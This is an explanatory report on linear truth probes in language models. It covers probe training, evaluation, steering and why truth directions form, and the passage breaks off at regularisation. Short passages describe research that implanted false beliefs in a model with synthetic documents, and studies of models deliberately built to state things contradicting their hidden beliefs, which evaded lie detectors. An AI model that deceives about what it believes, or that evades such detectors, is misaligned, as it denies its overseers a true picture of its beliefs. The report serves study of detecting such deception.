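# Linear probes for truth in language models and how they handle normative claims

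## What is a truth probe?

A truth probe is a small classifier that labels a statement true or false using only the numbers a language model computes while processing it, not the text itself. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then apply it to new ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are contemplating.

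Linear probes predate today's chatbots. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them to study image-recognition networks, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell extended the idea to truth in language models in 2023, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Using a probe requires access to a model's internals, so most published work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models studied mostly have up to about 70 billion parameters.

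### From a sentence to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and then revises all the lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "bat" loses features related to the animal if "baseball" came up earlier in the text. A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

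Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in every activation, according to *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 340 activations, one for each token at each layer, and anyone building a probe has to choose which to read.

Researchers usually train probes on activations from a middle layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested. They take the activation at the end of the statement, where it can reflect the whole claim, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the activation over "Chicago" cannot reflect the word "Canada", which comes later.

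Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this directly. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they replaced Toronto with Chicago, which made the statement false, and ran the model again. They swapped in the saved activations one at a time and recorded how far each swap pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps mattered in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They trained their probes on the activation over the full stop. This is a good convention but not a general rule, since in the 70-billion-parameter version the full stop played the same role for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

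The alternative is to average the activations of all the tokens. This avoids relying on one position, but it includes tokens like "The city of", which come before any claim has been made. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, compared the two methods while studying how a model's concepts shift when it is prompted to answer as a liberal or a conservative. The shifts correlated at 0.95 between the two methods, but averaging made them about half as large. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to using the last token because the signal may not remain intact until then. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", for example, the claim is complete at "Latvia", before the full stop. Their probe searches for the informative tokens instead.

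### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called the truth direction, and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false", so b sets the threshold between them. To get a number between 0 and 1, researchers usually pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12.

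Training means finding w and b. The simplest way, which Marks and Tegmark favour, is the difference-in-means probe: take the average activation of the true statements and subtract the average activation of the false ones. (Other methods adjust w step by step to reduce an error, and can arrive at a different arrow.)

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The true mean is (2.5, 1.5) and the false mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between them is w = (2, 1). A natural place for the threshold is halfway between the means, at (1.5, 1), where w·x = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Setting b = −4 makes the score zero there. A new statement with activation (2, 0.5) has a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 − 4 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true.

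| Statement | Activation | Score | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| True | (3, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| False | (0, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| False | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| New | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Marks and Tegmark first subtract the average of all activations, so their version needs no constant. The two versions give identical results when there are equal numbers of true and false statements.

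The sigmoid always gives a number between 0 and 1, but that doesn't establish that the new statement has a 62% chance of being true. Doubling both w and b would raise the 0.62 to 0.73 without changing any verdict in the table.

### Fact, label and belief

"True" in the worked example could mean three things. The first is the fact itself. Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, so "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false however anyone labels it. The second is the label, the 0 or 1 that someone assigned to the statement and that the probe is trained to predict. The third is what the model internally treats as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use Bissau to show that the second and third can differ. Anyone with a map can label the statement false, but the city may never have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model has no internal judgement for the label to match.

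A dataset's labels can also differ from the facts. One of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark borrowed for testing labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which a botanist would accept but a cook might not. Even their own list of cities, which they built to be uncontroversial, labels the statement that Sevastopol is in Ukraine as true. Most governments agree, but Russia, which annexed Crimea in 2014, does not.

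A truth probe can be wrong about the facts while correctly reflecting what the model represents as true. Researchers can create this mismatch deliberately. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if some false claim were true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then fitted an ordinary truth probe to the altered model, using general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exception was the most blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

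In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained a second kind of probe specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, and it separated most of them from genuine truths. The model's activations therefore still differed between the two, though this need not mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein use "belief" for an internal representation of a claim as true or false that the model uses to work out what to output. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges that it is disputed whether language models have beliefs in any proper sense. This report uses the word as shorthand for what a model internally treats as true.

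Most training sets avoid the problem by using statements so simple that fact, label and belief very probably agree. This keeps the training data clean, but a good score on it cannot show which of the three the probe has picked up.

### Measuring how well a probe works

Accuracy is the share of statements on which the probe's verdict matches the label, and it depends on the threshold. If b is set to 0 in the worked example, all four training statements score above zero, so the probe classifies them all as true and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The probe's direction is unchanged, though, and both true statements still score higher than both false ones.

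AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this second kind of success. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, so the example probe gets 1 with either value of b. A value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. When AUROC is high but accuracy is poor, the probe usually has a good direction and a badly placed threshold.

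Neither number means much when measured on the statements used for training. A probe on Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 weights, so it could fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on statements held out from training. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%; *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a 70/30 split. If the statements come in matched pairs, both members should go on the same side of the split, as they do in the work of Kozlowski and colleagues. Otherwise, training on one statement can raise the probe's test score on its nearly identical partner.

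A probe can look better than it is even when it is tested on held-out data from the same dataset. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the letters and words of the statements, without a language model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers did little better than chance. On the two that compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), they scored 0.97 to 0.99 because the number words are enough to predict the answer, so a probe's score of 0.99 on those datasets is almost no evidence about the model.

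A more demanding test is transfer, which means training on one dataset and testing on another with a different topic or structure. Garg's word-based classifier, trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer. Wording cannot explain the probes' score, so the activations for true statements about numbers and true statements about Spanish words must share some feature, though transfer alone does not establish that this feature is truth.

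### Why not just ask the model?

Asking a model whether a statement is true often works, but its answer and its activations sometimes disagree, and the answer is not always the better guide. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, probes separated true from false perfectly in all six, with an AUROC of 1. But two of the raw models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" to nearly everything. The strength of their preference for "False" was also a poor guide, with an AUROC of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27, worse than guessing, for Apertus. Post-training largely fixed both models. A probe would have added nothing for two other raw models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which already answered perfectly.

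In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a gap in ordinary question answering too. They gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often a correct answer outranked an incorrect one. A linear classifier on the activations ranked answers better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by an average relative margin of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in a thousand attempts.

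The other reason to use a probe is that a model might state what it internally treats as false, which makes asking it again a weak check. Herrmann and Levinstein list detecting deception among the main reasons to measure belief from the inside. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models whose statements contradicted their hidden beliefs, as their written reasoning confirmed. Detectors that read activations had worked increasingly well on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that in some settings common probes do worse than simply asking the model. A probe is best treated as a second source of evidence, useful mainly when it disagrees with the model's own answer.

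### A moral statement

A probe's arithmetic doesn't restrict it to facts. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes on 4,000 pairs of everyday actions, each with one acceptable action and one unacceptable one. In one pair, someone misses a shift after telling a supervisor about a genuine illness, and someone else lies about being ill to get out of work. An AI model drafted the pairs and AI agents revised them, so the labels originated with AI, but few people would dispute the labels in this example.

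"It is wrong to lie to your supervisor about being ill" is a normative claim, a claim about what is right, wrong or ought to be done. "The city of Paris is in France" is a descriptive claim, a claim about how things are. A probe will produce a score for either sentence, but training it on both requires a target for each. The target for the Paris sentence can be checked against a map. For the sentence about lying, a target of 1 could mean that the claim is true in the same way as the Paris claim, or only that the labellers accept it. If the employee has a sick child at home and no leave left, and seven in ten labellers still say the lie is wrong, it is unclear whether the target should be 1, 0.7 or something that is not on the scale from false to true.

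## How do true and false statements come apart inside a model?

The main evidence for a truth direction comes from statements far simpler than the one about lying to a supervisor. Marks and Tegmark first looked for such a direction in the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA-2, and later in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

### The statements and the two clusters

They generated most of their statements from templates. One dataset has 1,496 statements that place a city in a country, another has 354 statements that translate a Spanish word, and two more have 1,980 number comparisons each, one with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than". They made further datasets by adding "not" to the city and translation statements, and by joining two city statements with "and" or "or".

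Several details of the datasets make it harder for a probe to succeed by a shortcut. The false city statements name each wrong country about as often as it appears in the true ones. China has many large cities, so its name would otherwise appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could learn to detect the name instead of truth. In the "and" statements, each half is true with probability 0.71, so the whole is true about half the time (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the Spanish words by hand and deleted those with more than one good translation.

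They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotting the activations along the top two directions reduces each one from thousands of numbers to a point on a flat plot. The method doesn't use the true/false labels, yet in the simple datasets the true statements formed one cluster and the false ones another. When they removed the top few directions from the activations, a newly trained probe could barely separate true from false. The clusters were clear partly because the statements in these datasets differ in little except truth. In a more varied set of claims about companies, the plot showed three clusters, one for each sentence template.

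The clusters emerge as the model processes the statement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." in six small models. Before the first layer, the AUROC at the last token is 0.5 when the statements end with a full stop, because that token is the same in both. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the AUROC averaged 0.534. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes on city statements are near-perfect from layer 4 of 32, while true equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" separate from false ones much later.

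### Transfer between topics, and model size

Garg's word-based classifier failed to transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations. Every probe-training method that Marks and Tegmark tried on LLaMA-13B reached at least 92% accuracy on the same transfer.

Other transfers worked less well. In LLaMA-13B, the direction that separated true from false plain city statements was roughly at right angles to the one for negated city statements, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. One explanation is that the model has no truth feature, only others that happen to match truth in each dataset, such as how strongly it associates a city with a country. Another is that it has a separate truth feature for each type of statement. Marks and Tegmark favour a third explanation, that the model has a single truth feature, but probes mix it up with features that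 match truth in some datasets and oppose it in others. For example, the association between city and country is high for true plain statements and low for true negated ones, so training on both should cancel it out. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites did transfer better, though Marks and Tegmark accept that this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Transfer also improved with size across the three LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark take this to mean that small models mostly represent surface features, which can separate true from false within one dataset but not across several, while larger models also represent more abstract features. A similar shift occurs across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated city statements start out opposite, become perpendicular and eventually align.

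Three model sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general trend. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes performed worse in every model tested as statements moved away from familiar phrasing, and that the decline may be greater in larger models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the truth directions for different question-answering tasks were nearly perpendicular.

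### Changing the model's answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the truth direction affects the output, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B. Their prompt listed several Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one for the model to label. At the end of the unmarked statement, they added the truth direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled the change so that it would raise the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement.

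They measured how much of the gap between false and true statements the change closed:

effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Here D is the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the change raises D for false statements to its original value for true ones. The calculation for turning true statements false swaps the roles of the true and false statements.

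The table gives the results for LLaMA-13B. Logistic regression is the standard iterative alternative to difference in means. The last two rows use directions for likely text, which the next part explains.

| Direction trained on | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
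| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Directions learned from statements about cities changed the model's judgement of Spanish translations, so what they capture is not specific to geography. The best direction closed 95% of the gap for false statements. For true statements it overshot, moving the model from answering TRUE with an average probability of 77% to answering FALSE with 92%. In LLaMA-2-13B, the same method and training data gave effects of 0.85 for false statements and 0.95 for true ones.

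### Truth or likelihood?

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe might detect how likely a statement is to appear in text instead of whether it is true. True statements are often more likely than false ones. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is more likely than "The city of Paris is in Japan".

To separate truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in the token the model ranked either most likely or 100th most likely. These probes learned to detect likelihood. They did better than chance on some of the true/false datasets but generally did poorly, especially where truth and likelihood diverge, as in number comparisons. For example, LLaMA-13B gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

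Negated statements separate truth from likelihood more clearly, because related words tend to make them both more likely and false. For example, LLaMA-13B's most likely completion of "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to a whole statement correlates with its truth at −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked only likelihood would do worse than guessing on these datasets, but truth probes trained on other datasets often did well.

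The intervention results are less conclusive. Marks and Tegmark say the likelihood directions have a much smaller effect than the corresponding truth directions. This is true for logistic regression, where the false-to-true effect was 0.01 for likelihood and 0.52 for cities. For difference in means, the effects were 0.61 and 0.72, which is not a large gap. Likelihood alone can't explain the probes' success, but the two directions probably overlap. The probes might also be tracking whether a statement is widely believed or easy to verify, since nearly all the true statements in the simple datasets are both.

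### Why would a truth direction form?

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model trained only to predict text learns to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability, and so predict the page better. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful kinds of writers, which they distinguish by vocabulary and style. The new explanation works even if both kinds write in the same style.

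To check the premise that false statements cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of about 71,000 event mentions were false. If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This evidence is indirect because the annotations record whether the article presents an event as having happened. A merger that a company denies counts as false even in an accurate article, so the clusters may consist of denials rather than errors.

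### A one-layer model that tracks truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a very small model in which the effect appears. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest, so a correct first attribute makes a correct second one more likely.

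Suppose ρ is 0.8, and there are so many attributes that a random one is almost never correct. A model that has memorised the capitals but ignores the first pair does best by always giving "Tokyo" a probability of 0.8 and spreading 0.2 over everything else. A model that tracks truth can give "Tokyo" nearly 1 after "France Paris", and spread its probability evenly after "France Rome". Prediction error, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability given to the actual next token. Tracking truth saves log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits in true texts and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits in false ones, so the average saving per text is

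0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

The general formula is −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). It peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model that learns this has a single attention layer, which transforms each token so far and averages the results. A normalisation step then divides the list of numbers by its length, so that every list ends up the same overall size. In the simplest version each word has its own slots in the list, which lets the researchers see what each token contributes:

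1. "France" subtracts from the slot for France and adds to the slot that predicts "Paris".
2. "Paris" does the reverse, adding to the slot for France and subtracting from the slot that predicts "Paris". In "France Paris", the contributions cancel.
3. "Rome" adds to the slot for Italy and subtracts from the slot that predicts "Rome". In "France Rome", nothing cancels, and four slots keep a leftover value.
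4. Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can read.

To illustrate the last step with numbers, suppose each leftover has size 1, and every list also contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

| Text | Leftovers | Length | Position marker after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
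| France Paris | none | √2 = 1.41 | 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 |
| France Rome | four | √6 = 2.45 | 1 / 2.45 = 0.41 |

The position marker was 1 for both texts, but it is now larger for the true one. A probe that applies a threshold between 0.41 and 0.71 to this number alone classifies both texts correctly.

Without normalisation, no linear probe on this model could separate the true texts from the false ones. Before that step, the list for each text is the subject's contribution plus the attribute's. The lists for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore add up to the same total as the lists for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any weighted sum gives the two true texts the same combined score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true texts above a threshold and both false ones below it.

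The same division adjusts the model's confidence. When "Japan" follows a true pair, the list contains little besides the signal for "Tokyo", so that signal stays strong after normalisation. After a false pair, the leftovers take up more of the list and the signal is weaker. In the idealised version, "Tokyo" then only ties with "Paris", the correct attribute of the first subject.

### Two phases of learning

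Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all of the model's parameters, using 512 subjects and texts that were 99% true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. At that point it gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1, even after a false pair. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time. It fits the mechanism that memorisation came first, because "Rome" can only clash with "France" once the model has stored "Paris". With 99.9% true texts the signal took longer to appear, and with 100% it never did.

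The same two phases occurred in small transformers of 2 to 9 layers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. The sentences came in pairs that were either both true or both false. The researchers trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, so these experiments don't show whether a truth signal learned for one relation carries over to another.

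### Checks in pretrained models

Ordinary models are a harder test because nobody arranged their training data to have this property. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting false sentences first instead of true ones made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Adding a difference-in-means direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but false sentences are usually also unlikely text, and a model might become less confident after any unlikely text.

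They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. They placed a factual statement after either true or false statements and trained a probe to tell which kind came before it. The uncertainty gap in the table is how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Uncertainty gap |
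|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The two phases are much less distinct here, since the probe improves while the model is still memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it. The general idea therefore has more support in a real model than the specific mechanism, which they present as one of several possible routes.

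### What co-occurrence does and does not predict

If this account is right, truth probes should do worse on facts that the model hasn't stored, because the model has nothing to compare the statement with. Vicidomini's results are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on 45 pairs of well-known facts but 0.85 on CounterFact, where the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of facts. CounterFact also covers more varied relations, which may account for some of the drop.

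In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training, and a falsehood repeated often enough would take its place. The account therefore does not predict that the direction tracks what is actually true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied a related question by training models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution that could have been generated. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was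 49%, but it was 56% for another false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem.

Krestnikov measured the models' outputs, not their activations, but the results suggest that learning to predict text favours truth mainly when errors are disorganised rather than consistent. Popular misconceptions are closer to consistent errors.

Co-occurrence also does not guarantee that all topics share a single truth direction. A shared signal lowers prediction error only if a text's accuracy on one topic predicts its accuracy on another, and Ravfogel and colleagues used one relation at a time in their experiments.

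Moral claims probably cluster in text as well. A page that condemns eating meat is more likely than most to condemn fur farming, so a model could predict the page's text better by tracking its moral outlook, just as it could by tracking its accuracy. Whether moral outlook and accuracy would share a direction depends on whether factually accurate texts tend to share a moral outlook. They may agree that "lying to your supervisor is wrong", which few texts of any kind reject. But accurate texts take both sides on the ethics of eating meat, so co-occurrence with facts gives a model little reason to group either answer with true statements.

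## What does each training objective teach the probe?

Suppose a training set contains many statements about the ethics of eating meat, with activations so similar that a probe has to give them all the same score. Annotators labelled 70% of them true and the rest false. The score the probe learns for this group depends on its training objective. Cross-entropy and squared error push it towards 0.7. The hinge loss of a support vector machine pushes it towards the majority label, "true". Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, pushes it towards 0 or 1 however the annotators split.

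In the formulas below, y is a statement's label (1 for true, 0 for false), s is the probe's score w·x + b, and p is the sigmoid of that score. Among statements the probe cannot distinguish, q is the share labeled true, which is 0.7 here.

### Cross-entropy and squared error

Logistic regression fits a linear probe by minimising cross-entropy:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A true statement costs −ln p and a false one costs −ln(1 − p). If the label is false, an output of 0.9 costs 2.3 and an output of 0.99 costs 4.6. The average loss over a group of lookalike statements is

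−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero when q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which simplifies to p = q. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the probe outputs q.

Squared error, also known as the Brier loss, is (p − y)². Its average over the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so squared error has the same minimum. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls losses with this property strictly proper, meaning the true probability is the only output that minimises the expected loss.

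The table gives the average loss for the statements about meat.

| Output p | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 |

The two losses differ in how strongly a single statement affects the probe. The derivative with respect to the score s is p − y for cross-entropy and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for squared error. If a statement is labeled "false" and the probe outputs 0.99, these derivatives are 0.99 and 0.02. Cross-entropy therefore shifts the probe much further to reduce a confident mismatch, even if the label is an annotator's mistake.

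In both cases, q describes the labels. A probe that outputs 0.7 for the statements about meat has learned how the annotators split, not how likely the statements are to be true. Training on the share itself, with 0.7 as the target for every statement, would lead to the same minimum.

### The hinge loss

A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) for a true statement and max(0, 1 + s) for a false one. A true statement costs nothing once its score reaches 1, and a false one costs nothing at −1 or below. For scores between −1 and 1, the average loss over a group is

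q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2q)s

This is a straight line that slopes downwards if q is above one half, so the loss falls until s reaches 1. Beyond 1, the true statements reduce the loss no further and the false ones keep adding to it, so the loss rises again. The best score is therefore 1 whether q is 0.51 or 0.99. If q is below one half, the best score is −1, and at exactly one half, every score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

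For the statements about meat, a score of 1 gives an average hinge loss of 0.6, while a more hesitant 0.4 gives 0.84. The hinge loss thus teaches a probe only whether q is above or below one half. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) concludes that the hinge loss is unsuitable for estimating probabilities. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) says that most commonly used losses are strictly proper losses in another form, and that the hinge loss is the main exception.

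Platt scaling can turn a trained SVM's scores into probabilities, as in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). It keeps the SVM's direction and fits a sigmoid to its scores s, 1/(1 + e^(−(as + c))), choosing a and c to minimise cross-entropy. This can recover some of the lost information because a linear SVM's scores rise gradually along its direction and cannot jump from −1 to 1 between neighbouring groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that without calibration, an output of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain about the statement or that the probe cannot separate true from false.

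The choice between these losses matters little for "The city of Paris is in France", because q is close to 1 and all of them favour a confident "true". It matters more for contested claims, where q can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Correcting the difference in means

The difference-in-means probe doesn't minimise an error on individual statements, so nothing ties its output to q. It also ignores how widely the activations spread within each class. Marks and Tegmark describe a correction for this:

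w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activations varies around its class average and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons other than truth. The result is the same as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

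For example, suppose activations have two numbers and truth affects only the first. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Formality affects both numbers equally, adding to them in formal sentences and subtracting from them in informal ones, with a variance of 4. Each number also has unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Then

Σ = [5 4; 4 5]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The difference in means is (2, 0), and the corrected direction is proportional to (5, −4).

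| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −3 |
| True and informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 3 |

The uncorrected probe gets both statements wrong because formality has shifted the first number. The corrected probe uses the second number to estimate that shift and subtracts it.

The correction can cause errors on new data. Suppose something unrelated to formality raises the second number by 3 in another dataset. An ordinary true statement now has the activation (1, 3). The uncorrected probe still scores it 2, but the corrected one scores it 5 − 12 = −7 and classifies it as false. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend the correction only for statements drawn from the same source as the training data. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, left it out because they also tested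 on other kinds of input.

In this example, the best direction for classifying statements differs from (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes these as two separate directions a linear probe might target. Logistic regression is fitted to find the classifying direction, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that it can tilt away from the truth direction, as LDA does here. This may explain why their difference-in-means directions changed the model's answers more than their logistic regression directions did.

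LDA can also produce probabilities. If the activations of each class are Gaussian and both classes have the same covariance, the sigmoid of the LDA score equals q, provided that the constant b accounts for the midpoint between the classes and their relative sizes. Logistic regression then finds nearly the same direction as LDA. According to *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026), the two methods differ visibly when the covariances differ or one class is much larger than the other.

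### One set of weights for every statement

The derivations for cross-entropy and squared error assumed that a probe's output for each group can vary independently. A linear probe uses the same weights for all groups, so it can only approximate q. Suppose three equally large groups of statements lie at −1, 0 and 1 along the only direction in which the activations vary, and their shares of positive labels are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The probe's output can only rise, fall or stay level along this direction. A slope either way would fit one of the outer groups better and the other worse, so the best-fitting logistic regression is level. It outputs 0.3, the overall share of positive labels, for every statement, although none of the three groups has that share.

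The opposite problem is more common, because probes often have more weights than training statements. Each group then contains a single statement, so q is 0 or 1. On the statements about meat, such a probe could fit each label individually without learning the 70/30 split.

Once a probe separates the training data perfectly, cross-entropy has no minimum, because multiplying w and b by any number greater than 1 reduces it. The four training statements in the first worked example had scores of 1, 4, −3 and −2, for an average cross-entropy of 0.127. Doubling the weights and constant reduces this to 0.037, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to about 0.00001. The tenfold increase also raises the new statement's output from 0.62 to 0.99, without any new information about that statement. As training continues, the direction of w converges on the one with the widest gap between the classes, which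 is the direction an SVM finds.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

average cross-entropy + λ × (sum of squared weights)

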